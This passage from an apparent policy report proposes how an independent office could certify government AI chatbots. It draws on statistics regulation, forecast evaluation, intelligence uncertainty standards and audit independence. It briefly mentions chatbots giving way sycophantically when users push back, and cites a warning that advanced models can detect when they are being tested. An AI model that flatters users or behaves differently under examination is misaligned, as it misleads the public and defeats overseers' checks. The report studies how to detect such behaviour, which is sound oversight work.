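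Regaining accreditation has been very slow in England and Wales. The Authority set 16 requirements, and after a year *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015), a letter from the National Statistician to Dilnot, reported good progress on them. Nine years later the figures were still unaccredited. OSR's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) found that weak Home Office oversight of the forces' data remained a significant risk to quality, and listed improvements it considered critical before any re-assessment. Scotland's recorded crime figures lost their designation in July 2014 and regained it in September 2016. Scotland's single police force may have made the data easier to fix.

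The sanction warned readers at once, but it didn't force anyone to fix the data quickly. ONS still publishes the figures every quarter without the badge.

The Authority also warned in its report that designation does not mean that "the statistics are always correct" (quoted in Williams, 2014, *Police Recorded Crime statistics need some honest effort*, a comment for the think tank Civitas). A truthfulness certificate would need the same warning.

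### A forecaster that publishes its own misses

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official economic and fiscal forecasts since 2010. Twice a year, it publishes a central forecast and shows how far the outcome might differ from it, using methods such as alternative scenarios and fan charts. A fan chart shows a range of outcomes that widens further into the future.

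Its legislation also requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three sets of predictions for the financial year 2024–25 with what happened:

| Prediction for 2024–25 | Real GDP growth | Inflation | Government borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, central scenario | 2.0% | 2.0% | £116 billion |
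| March 2023 forecast | 2.1% | 0.6% | £85 billion |
| March 2024 forecast | 1.2% | 1.6% | £87 billion |
| **Outcome** | **1.5%** | **2.4%** | **£152 billion** |

The OBR's March 2024 forecast, made only weeks before the financial year began, put borrowing £65 billion too low. The OBR isn't responsible for all of that error, because its central forecast assumes that the government will do what it has announced, and the Budget that autumn raised departmental spending substantially. So the OBR divides its misses into the effects of later policy, the effects of the economy, changes in how statisticians classify items, and a remainder it attributes to the fiscal forecast itself. Without this breakdown, a reader might blame a forecaster for failing to predict a decision that ministers hadn't announced.

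The breakdown also shows errors that the totals hide. The March 2024 forecast for total tax and other receipts was within about £0.4 billion of the outcome, on more than £1.1 trillion. But the economy had added £20 billion to receipts that the OBR didn't expect, and its fiscal forecast had overestimated receipts by about the same amount, so the two errors cancelled out. The July 2020 scenario was the closest of the three on borrowing because its errors also largely offset each other. It put spending £216 billion too low and receipts £180 billion too low.

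That scenario also shows how a forecaster can be open about one uncertainty and miss another. In July 2020 the OBR published upside and downside scenarios beside the central one because nobody knew how badly the pandemic would damage the economy. GDP then followed a path between the upside and central scenarios. But all three assumed the same path for inflation, and prices rose by 23.8% over the period, not the 7.7% they assumed.

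Forecasters whose work will be scored have to commit to a number and a date, because nobody can score "borrowing may remain elevated". Scoring also separates bad luck from bias. If *e* is the outcome minus the forecast, the average of *e* over many years shows whether the forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low, while the average size of *e*, ignoring its sign, shows how large the misses usually are. Misses of +10 and −10 average zero, so that forecaster is inaccurate but not biased. The OBR's forecasts for insurance premium tax have consistently been too low, which suggests a bias, and it plans to assess other ways of predicting that tax. It has already changed its assumptions about how energy prices feed through to other prices, after underestimating how long inflation would last.

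Ranges can also be scored if there are enough of them, because a single outcome outside its range proves very little. If a forecaster gives 20 ranges and says each has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about 16 should contain it. If only 10 do, the ranges are probably too narrow.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the OBR evaluates its own forecasts. Some economists argue that it underestimated how much the extra spending in the October 2024 Budget would boost the economy. The OBR concluded that it probably hadn't, since growth in 2025 was weaker than it had forecast. It acknowledges that nobody can observe what would have happened without the Budget, and it promises to return to the question. Its conclusion may well be right, but the OBR has an interest in finding that its forecasts were sound. It faces no formal penalty for a bad forecast, and the main safeguard for readers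 is that it publishes its data and presents the report to Parliament, so critics can redo the calculations.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, failed in its description of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes and used terms of confidence without explaining them. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. A 2007 directive turned this requirement into standards for analysts.

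The version now in use, Intelligence Community Directive 203, dates from 2015 and has since had technical amendments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It adds nine standards of "tradecraft", the craft of building and writing an assessment. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, for instance, and consider other explanations. When they express a likelihood, they have to use one of these sets of terms:

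| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands stop short of 0% and 100%, so they include no term for certainty. They also vary in width. "Likely" covers probabilities from just over 50% to 80%, a wide range for a reader deciding whether to act.

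Analysts must separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in that estimate. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, such as the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. If you have tossed a coin 10,000 times and about half the tosses came up heads, you can say with high confidence that the chance of heads next time is roughly even. You might give the same probability for a stranger's coin that you have never seen, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change your mind. An official deciding whether to wait for more intelligence needs to know how much new information could change the estimate.

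The directive therefore bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may notice only "high" and conclude that the attack is nearly certain.

A separate standard requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. The CIA's Sherman Kent had drawn a similar line decades earlier in *Words of Estimative Probability*, using a photograph of an airfield. The camera recorded the airfield and the aircraft on it, and these were facts. That the airfield was military was a judgement, about 90% secure on Kent's reckoning, because every aircraft in view was military. The briefer was right to say "almost certainly". (In the current bands, 90% would be "very likely".)

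Another standard requires analysts to explain when a major judgement has changed since earlier reports, whereas America.gov's answer about the 2020 election changed overnight without explanation. Analysts also mustn't avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That standard would count against version B of the invented benefits assistant, which gave no answer to 60 questions that the guidance settles.

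Whether analysts follow all this in practice is less certain. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used the framework. He calls the seven-point scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says much of the best work happens in a quick email or phone call, where nobody consults it. This is one person's recollection, and part of his complaint is that analysts write "likely" instead of giving percentages, a choice the directive allows. He also writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards, meaning less than 30% of the time. "Quite unlikely" isn't in the directive's table, so without the figure readers would have had to guess what he meant.

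### Grading the reports and hearing the analysts

Each intelligence agency must evaluate its own reports against the standards and describe this work each year to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office also evaluates reports from all the agencies. Each year it picks subjects or regions for review, rates a set of reports and sends its findings to Congress. The results are used mostly for training, and the directive sets no penalty for a report that expresses uncertainty poorly.

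Analysts who think someone has distorted a judgement can go to the analytic ombuds, a senior official with no other duties. They normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, but can skip these if they believe the agency won't protect their confidentiality. The ombuds can advise them, arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry.

The best-known use of the post came after the 2020 US election. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on how the agencies had described foreign interference. He found that analysts working on China had been reluctant to call its actions interference, partly because they disagreed with the administration's policies, while analysts working on Russia complained that managers had held their work back. The two groups had also applied different standards to similar behaviour. A reviewer who read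 only one group's reports could easily have missed the inconsistency.

### Asking an agency to correct itself

The US Information Quality Act requires federal agencies to let affected people seek corrections to the information the agencies publish. Congress passed it in December 2000 as a short section of a large spending law. The Act also told OMB to write guidelines on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of that information. Someone who thinks a published claim falls short of the guidelines files a request with the agency, which decides whether to correct it. If the agency refuses, that person can ask it to reconsider.

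The courts have given this procedure little force. In 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade body, and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged a federal health agency's statements about salt and blood pressure. The agency rejected the challenge, and they sued. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the case and held that the Act creates no legal right to accurate information.

Agencies have to report to OMB how many complaints they received and how they handled them. But a success rate based on these reports would be hard to interpret. The agency that published a claim also rules on complaints about it, so a low rate could reflect weak complaints or stubborn agencies. The people who file complaints are also unlikely to be typical readers, because a company with sales at stake has far more reason to write a technical challenge than a member of the public.

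### What carries over to a chatbot

The crime case is the most useful precedent, because ONS lost the badge for being unable to show that its data were good. An assurance office could likewise fail an agency that doesn't know which documents its chatbot searches, or that keeps no record of changes to the chatbot's instructions, even if every answer in a sample were right. Like ONS, the agency would often be publishing under its own name what someone else's system produced. Penalising the agency gives it a reason to demand information from its supplier before signing the contract, although the penalty seems harsh.

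Fixed meanings for words of likelihood also carry over well to chatbots. If "probably" means 55–80%, an examiner can collect the answers in which a chatbot uses "probably" and check whether 55–80% of them are right. This is easier than checking the OBR's forecasts of annual borrowing, because an examiner can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, while the OBR gets one outcome a year. But somebody has to supply the correct answers. The amount the government borrowed is eventually known, whereas a person who gets bad advice about a benefit may never find out that it was wrong.

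Separating likelihood from confidence would also work for the benefits assistant. When someone asks about a charity's gift, the assistant could reply that the gift probably doesn't count as income, then add in a second sentence that the guidance doesn't mention charities. The person would learn both the best guess and how little evidence supports it.

An ombuds could also work for AI, but only for the people involved with the system. An engineer whose manager has said to keep a chatbot away from an embarrassing topic could report it in confidence, just as an analyst can. A chatbot's own explanation of an answer can't be relied on in the same way, because it is also generated and may not describe what produced the answer.

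Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation sets three standards for how any public body communicates statistics and analysis in public. These arguably already cover a government chatbot that quotes an official figure, although a reply to one person may not count as public, and most questions about benefits don't involve statistics.

The first difference is volume. OSR completed eight assessments last year, and the OBR makes two forecasts a year. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day produces 3.65 million a year, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 304,000 hours. Sampling solves much of this problem. An examiner needs to read about 1,800 answers, which would take 150 hours, to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point.

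Sampling works poorly for rare faults, however. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 misleads somebody every day on average, but a sample of 1,800 answers has only about a one in six chance of including even one case. The statistics regulator has help with such problems because everybody sees the same published figure, and an economist or a journalist may notice that it looks odd, whereas only one person sees a chatbot's answer. That also limits a procedure like the one in the Information Quality Act. Correcting a web page fixes it for every later reader, but a complaint about one answer doesn't ensure that the chatbot will answer the next person correctly.

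An intelligence report has an author who can explain why the evidence made an attack "likely" and not "very likely", and who may lose standing if the judgement was careless. A chatbot's answers have no such author, so an examiner has to look for responsibility among the people who chose the model, its sources and its instructions.

The hardest difference to handle is that the system keeps changing. The statistics code partly addresses this by requiring advance notice of new methods and, where possible, recalculated earlier figures. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to run the same questions through the old and new versions before the switch, so that readers can see what changed. An office would also have to watch for faults shared across systems. Seven sets of statistics lost their accreditation on the same day because they used the same survey, and a fault in one popular model could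 similarly affect dozens of government chatbots at once.

OSR's timetable wouldn't work for chatbots. A producer of suspended statistics has 12 months to put them right, and in that time an agency might replace its chatbot's model more than once. The assurance office would then be deciding whether to restore a certificate to a version no longer in use.

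## Setting up the office: structure, independence and access

Before an assurance office starts work, its founders have to decide how many bodies will share the work, who can dismiss their heads, what the examiners may see and who pays them. Most of these decisions go into law, so they are harder to correct than flawed test questions.

### One body or several

The founders could create one body with separate teams for truthfulness, capability and compliance, or three bodies, each with its own head and budget. They could instead give the work to a new unit inside the national audit office, or license private organisations to examine the systems, as some American states have begun to do for commercial AI.

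Version A of the invented benefits assistant got 90% of the answerable questions right, but a quarter of all its answers were wrong. A single body under pressure to give one verdict might let the first figure outweigh the second. One argument for three separate bodies is that none of them could average the two. A rule against combining the findings would also prevent this inside one body, at almost no cost.

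The three kinds of certification also need people with different skills. A capability auditor has to know the subject and how to build a test set, while a compliance auditor reads contracts, statutes and records. A truthfulness examiner has to trace claims back to their sources and understand how developers train models. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance and related fields. The interviewees broadly agreed that the job takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how to apply these skills. The need for different skills is a reason to have specialist teams, but not much of a reason to have separate bodies, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the three bodies would compete to hire them.

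The risk of bargaining is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agency offers to publish its missing impact assessments, but lets the office's director know that a harsh finding on truthfulness would put the offer at risk. A director responsible for all three findings could soften that one to secure the assessments, while the head of a separate truthfulness body wouldn't have that incentive. A single office can get most of the same protection if each team's leader signs that team's finding and the director can publish a dissent but can't change the finding. The protection would be incomplete because the director would still control promotions.

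Separation has its own drawbacks. Each of the three bodies needs its own head, lawyers and secure room for confidential records. All three can also miss the same fault. America.gov's answer about the newborn hepatitis B shot complied with the site's rule on official sources, and an ordinary capability test might not include the question. If the truthfulness body thought court orders were the compliance body's responsibility, nobody would report the fault in the answer. Overlapping remits would prevent this but add to the duplicate work.

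Besides adding paperwork, duplicate requests can leave readers unable to compare the findings. An agency that hands over its records three times, months apart, will probably be describing three different versions of its chatbot. The 90% might apply to the spring version and the 25% to the summer one. Three bodies could avoid this by agreeing to examine the same version from a shared set of records, but they would then be working almost as a single body.

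Agencies might also apply only for the certificate that is easiest to get. If that is compliance, an agency can display that result and never apply for certification of truthfulness or capability. Parliament can prevent this by making all three examinations compulsory for the same systems and requiring the results to be published on one page.

One body with three teams therefore seems better than three separate bodies. It can make one request for records, test one version of the system and publish three separately signed findings on the same day. The case is weakest in a country whose government often pressures its oversight bodies, because one director is easier to pressure than three.

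That body could still sit inside the national audit office, which already has experienced auditors and a route to parliament. A new body would need years to match the AI work and staffing of an office like GAO. In April 2025 Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told senators that the agency had issued more than 50 reports on AI, developed a framework for auditing algorithms and tripled its staff working on AI, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Chief Dishes on Fed AI Data, Tracks DOGE Data Footprint*.

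An audit office would also risk its reputation by certifying a chatbot. GAO (2026) calls its reputation for objectivity, accuracy and nonpartisanship "the foundation on which all our work rests". Auditors would therefore be careful about issuing certificates, and might never issue one. The new unit would compete for staff with audits of defence and health spending, and the audit office couldn't credibly audit its own certificates. A unit of this kind is probably still the sensible way for a small country to start.

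### Independence on paper

The best available checklist for independence is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a set of eight principles for supreme audit institutions (SAIs) that the world's public auditors first endorsed in 2007. The principles wouldn't bind an assurance office outside the national audit office, but such an office would need the same protection from the agencies it examines.

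The head of the office should have a long, fixed term and be appointed and removed through a process independent of the executive. The usual method is to give parliament a part in the appointment and allow removal only for cause, such as misconduct or incapacity. The head should also be immune from prosecution for the office's normal work, so that an agency can't respond to a bad finding with a criminal complaint.

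INTOSAI's rule is that the executive should not control or direct auditors' access to the resources they need. Auditors should manage their own budget and be able to appeal to the legislature if it is too small. IDI, which supports public auditors, describes financial independence as the ability to apply directly to parliament for funds. The finance ministry then can't quietly remove an item from the request.

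The auditors also decide what their reports contain and when to issue them. They are free to publish once a report has been tabled in the legislature or delivered to the appropriate authority. But if the law makes a minister responsible for tabling the report, the minister can delay publication by not tabling it. An assurance office should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which it publishes the report even if the minister has not tabled it.

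The declaration's third principle, on the auditors' mandate, includes two rules that matter especially for chatbots. Auditors must stay out of the management of the bodies they audit, and their staff must not grow too close to those bodies. An examiner who finds a fault in a chatbot will often see how to fix it, and the agency will want to ask how. If the examiner rewrites the chatbot's instructions, the office will be certifying its own work at the next examination.

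INTOSAI concedes that no audit institution meets every provision in the declaration. A government can also satisfy many of the provisions on paper while ignoring them in practice.

### What happened to American watchdogs in 2025

A fixed term didn't protect the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces America's jobs and inflation figures. The commissioner needs Senate confirmation and has a four-year term, but the law doesn't limit the grounds for ending it early. In August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and accused her of faking the numbers. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* notes that there is no evidence that the bureau tried to undermine him. The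 revisions were large, but the bureau routinely revises its figures as more survey responses arrive.

The bureau then spent a year without a confirmed head. The White House withdrew its first nominee, E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, after economists criticised him. It then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had worked at the bureau since 2015. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

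A career economist ran the bureau in the meantime, and it continued to publish. The commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff, according to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*, so the bureau still had experienced staff while it lacked a permanent commissioner. But about a third of its leadership posts were vacant by January 2026, and it had cut back on data collection for lack of resources. Nobody can measure whether a future commissioner will hesitate over an unfavourable figure.

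Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, have a different safeguard. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one, but the law doesn't restrict what those reasons can be. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without doing either. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate those who had sued, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

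The offices of the dismissed inspectors general survived. The Small Business Administration's inspector general was among those dismissed, and in 2026 his former office still criticised the agency's handling of AI. An assurance office would benefit from the same resilience, which comes from career staff and legal duties that don't lapse when the head leaves. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows which inquiries the dismissed inspectors general would have opened.

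In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic weapons tests, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Its legal duties stayed the same. The law requires the office to have enough staff to carry them out but gives no number, so it offered little protection against an official who considered half the staff sufficient. A founder who wants a protected budget should specify an amount, or at least a formula.

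### Where an American office could sit

Rules that allow officials to be fired only for cause are now a weak safeguard in much of the US executive branch. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection Congress had given Federal Trade Commission members, and the president can now fire members of certain independent boards at will (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*). A separate case left a narrow exception for officials such as Federal Reserve board members (Blaze News, *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office — yet*, 2026). Lower courts are still working out how far the main ruling reaches. In November an appeals court considered whether the president could remove members of two obscure government boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

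The examiners may be vulnerable to dismissal too. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, accepted the government's argument that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove "inferior officers", who rank below the heads of departments. Two dismissed immigration judges have appealed, and the full bench of a federal appeals court has agreed to hear the case. A district judge in New York has since reached the opposite conclusion. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, quotes him as warning that the administration's position would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, the office's founders can't assume that civil-service law would protect an examiner who signs an unwelcome finding.

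Congress could avoid most of this by placing the office in the legislative branch, inside GAO or beside it. GAO's head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove that person. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such an office couldn't order an agency to switch off a chatbot. That limit seems worth accepting, because the office could still examine the chatbot and publish its findings, which would be its main product.

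Other countries can more easily protect the head of the office from dismissal. Britain's chief public auditor serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. Two simpler precautions would help in any country. The office could announce publication dates in advance, as statistical agencies do, so that a missing report is obvious. The law could also name a career deputy who takes over automatically if the head is dismissed.

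### Authorised posts and filled posts

An office can be safe from dismissal and still fail because it has nobody to do the work. On 14 October 2026 GAO reported on how the Pentagon oversees responsible use of AI, covering a department with 378 declared AI uses. The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in these systems through assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, according to Military Times. That is one person for every 126 uses, compared with one for every 38 if every post were filled. (The military services do much of the work themselves, so the division doesn't have to examine every use.)

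The department had also planned 64 efforts to put its principles into practice, and 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A council where parts of the department could share problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration might have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council still has no charter setting how often it should meet.

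Officials said the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies because its parent office was being restructured. That office had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering under secretary. A unit that checks AI now answers to the part of the department that develops technology, an arrangement that INTOSAI's principles are meant to prevent for auditors.

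The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, on the charter and on staffing, and the fact that the effort is incomplete doesn't necessarily mean the department has neglected it. But the rules behind the division are also weak. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, describes the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets as a memo and not a department instruction. Three of the 10 project officials GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

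Companies have had similar trouble with internal teams. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and argues that outsiders see little of such changes. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, advocates certification and so has a stake in the argument, but the Pentagon figures also support it, as the public learned about the seven empty posts through an outside auditor's questions.

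An assurance office should therefore publish its vacancies and unfinished work every quarter. It also needs a realistic staffing estimate. Reading 1,800 answers takes about 150 hours, so doing this for each of 100 systems a year would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working 1,650 hours each. Writing the questions, tracing sources, examining training records and arguing with agencies would take longer, perhaps several times as long. The office would still be small by government standards, but it would need people who can do the work, and government salary caps make them harder to hire.

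Even a fully staffed office couldn't examine everything. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, describe the usual approach of matching an audit's depth and cost to the system's risk. A chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit would get a full examination, while one that gives office opening hours might get a review lasting an afternoon.

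### What the examiners need to see

Examiners can work with three levels of access:

| Access | What the examiner gets | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Answers to questions typed in like any user | Whether confident answers are right, and whether answers change when the user pushes | Why the system answered as it did |
| Operating records | Logs, the operator's standing instructions, the documents retrieved for each answer, the change log | Whether the available evidence supported the answer, and whether an instruction shaped it | Whether a habit came from training |
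| Training records or weights | Instructions to human raters, their ratings, earlier versions of the model, or the model itself | Whether human feedback bent the answers | How the finished service behaves with real users |

*Weights* are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to produce its answers. Someone with the weights can run the model privately and examine its internal activity. They could also copy it, so developers guard the weights closely.

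Testing whether a system is honest about its uncertainty requires the least access. An examiner can ask it a thousand questions and compare how sure the answers sound with how often they are right, without knowing how the system works. Operating records still help the examiner choose a fair mix of the questions the public asks and check that the system treats real users as it treats the test. That check matters because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn, advanced models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them.

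An examiner can't properly judge how an assistant handles evidence without its operating records. Suppose the benefits assistant says flatly that a charity's gift doesn't count as income. The examiner can see through the interface that the answer is too confident, because the guidance doesn't mention charities. The examiner would need the log to tell whether the assistant found the right page and overstated it, or never found the page. The agency would fix the first problem by changing how the assistant writes and the second by changing how it searches.

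Through the interface alone, an examiner can detect sycophancy by objecting to a correct reply and seeing whether the assistant gives way. But the examiner can't tell whether the sycophancy came from training on human feedback or from an instruction to be agreeable. To find out, the examiner needs to know what developers told the raters to reward, and to compare the model before and after that stage of training.

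The office would seldom need to hold the weights. The developer could keep both versions on its own machines and run the office's questions on them while an examiner watches. This is slower and relies on the developer to run the versions it claims to, but it is far easier to negotiate. If the developer has deleted the earlier version, the examiner should say that the question about feedback is only partly answered.

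*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides the same material by who holds it. The developer holds upstream information, about how the model was built. Downstream information, about what happens in use, is held by the organisations that deploy the system, though often nobody collects it. America.gov involves two model developers, the White House studio that built the site, and the agency that runs it, so an examiner would have to combine records from four organisations.

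### What a vendor contract must grant

A law can give the office access to an agency's files, but the files may belong to a supplier. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithm, so the state auditor's authority to request data didn't help much. The agency failed to provide the data in a credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits.

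The time to fix this is before the agency signs. Besides the buyer's own right to test, the contract should give the assurance office these rights directly:

- **Records.** The supplier logs each answer with the documents retrieved and the version in use, and keeps the log for a fixed period.
- **Settings.** The office can read every standing instruction, including those that the supplier added.
- **Versions.** The supplier announces changes in advance and keeps the previous version available for comparison.
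- **Feedback.** The supplier hands over the rating instructions and a sample of ratings, or runs the office's tests on earlier versions.
- **Subcontractors.** The same duties apply to the company that built the underlying model.
- **Publication.** The supplier can point out trade secrets and factual mistakes, but it can't veto a finding.

Small agencies may struggle to get these terms from a large AI developer. A central buyer such as the General Services Administration would have more bargaining power, and a standard clause would save each agency from negotiating its own. Some developers may refuse to release training records at any price. The government then has to decide whether to buy a system whose use of human feedback the office can't certify.

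The supplier's worries about security are reasonable. Logs from a benefits chatbot would also contain details of the illnesses and debts of people who never agreed to be in an audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose controlled environments, such as the "data vaults" mentioned in the European Union's Digital Services Act, where examiners can read records but not freely copy them. Before testing, the examiners would write down their question, the version they are examining, and the evidence they need. If the supplier objected to a request, it would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide.

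Insufficient evidence would also be a valid finding, so that no one could earn a pass by withholding records. Financial auditors do the same when they issue a disclaimer of opinion. The report would list separately what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess.

Evaluators' access is much less useful if they can't publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings have already begun. An evaluator who has full access but can publish little may give the company an undeserved reputation for openness.

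### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organization is a body outside government, licensed or designated by it, that assesses AI systems. Supporters of the idea think that such organisations can hire specialists faster than a ministry can and pay them more. Four American states passed laws on them in 2026, which Kalkar and colleagues summarise:

| State | What the law sets up | Who must be examined |
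|---|---|---|
| California (September) | State designation for verifiers that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, by 2028. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | Nobody |
| Connecticut (May) | A pilot with up to five verifiers, who assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state | Nobody, but companies that pass can use the result as support in civil cases |
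| Illinois (July) | Yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, by competent and financially independent auditors | Large frontier developers |
| Virginia (April) | A study of whether verifiers would be feasible and useful | Nobody |

Only Illinois requires audits, and they concern catastrophic risks. California's scheme also deals mainly with models. Two federal proposals would have licensed verifiers examine frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models) or their models twice a year. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to what an assurance office would do because it examines systems, but it is voluntary. If this account of the laws is right, none of them would require an examination of a state's own benefits chatbot, even if it misled people for years.

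Kalkar and colleagues think this focus is a mistake. They want verifiers to examine AI in the settings where people use it, and to limit each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users. They work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market for evaluation, though they also propose strict controls on that market. Their argument fits government chatbots well, since the failures described so far have come from outdated pages, missing records and standing rules about sources, which a test of the model alone would miss.

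Private verifiers would bring back the problem of agencies seeking the more lenient certificate, and make it worse. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly passing an unfit chatbot (an invented figure), and their mistakes are independent. An agency that can keep applying until one of them passes its unfit chatbot has a 1 − 0.9⁵ chance of getting a certificate, or about 41%. In practice the verifiers would often make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance. But they would also know that strict firms lose customers, which would push them to be more lenient and raise the chance again.

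Their independence from the industry is also uncertain. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen and others at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. A government office would recruit from the same small pool, so it wouldn't avoid this entirely. It could at least bar examiners from selling advice to the companies they examine, as American law bars financial auditors from selling some services to their audit clients.

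It would probably work best for the office to hire private verifiers as contractors. They would run particular tests, such as those needing fluent speakers of a language or specialists in disability benefits, while the office chose them, checked their work and signed the findings. The office shouldn't also license verifiers, because it would then be regulating its own competitors. Kalkar and colleagues insist that the body that designates verifiers must not carry out evaluations itself.

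### Who pays

Credit ratings are the usual example of what can go wrong when the examined party pays the examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed. Groves and colleagues count an assessor as a third party only if it has no contract with the organisation it assesses. By that definition, a government agency that hires its own verifier gets second-party assurance.

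Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies still pay for verification but no longer choose their verifiers. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, on a sliding scale. A separately governed administrator would assign the verifiers and pay them as they completed agreed stages of work. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, and a company could object to a verifier only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Nobody would be paid more for passing a company or for finding more faults.

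Parts of this already exist. American companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the money.

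Government AI differs because public money pays for both the chatbot and the examination. Kalkar and colleagues want to spare taxpayers the cost, but that isn't really possible here, since a supplier charged for the examination would add it to the price of the contract. The aim is to keep the money from passing through anyone with an interest in the result. For example, an office funded through the finance ministry might have to ask it for money to investigate the ministry's own chatbot. The simplest way to avoid this is for parliament to fund the office directly for several years at a time, with a reserve for urgent examinations and retests.

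Some governments will prefer to charge the agencies, so that those using the most AI pay the most. The treasury should then collect the charge, and agencies should owe it whether they pass, fail or aren't examined that year. The charge shouldn't depend on how many AI systems an agency declares, because that would give every agency a reason to leave some out. The Small Business Administration left a pilot out of its inventory even without such a charge. A small percentage of each agency's technology budget would be a rougher measure of AI use but harder to avoid.

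## Writing a truthfulness standard that can be tested

Even with money, staff and access, an assurance office needs written criteria before it can certify anything. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, already gives auditors a general test for whether criteria are good enough to use. The test covers five qualities.

Relevant criteria lead to findings that help readers of the report make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different examiners to much the same result for the same system. Neutral criteria don't bias the result in anyone's favour, and understandable criteria produce findings that readers can follow.

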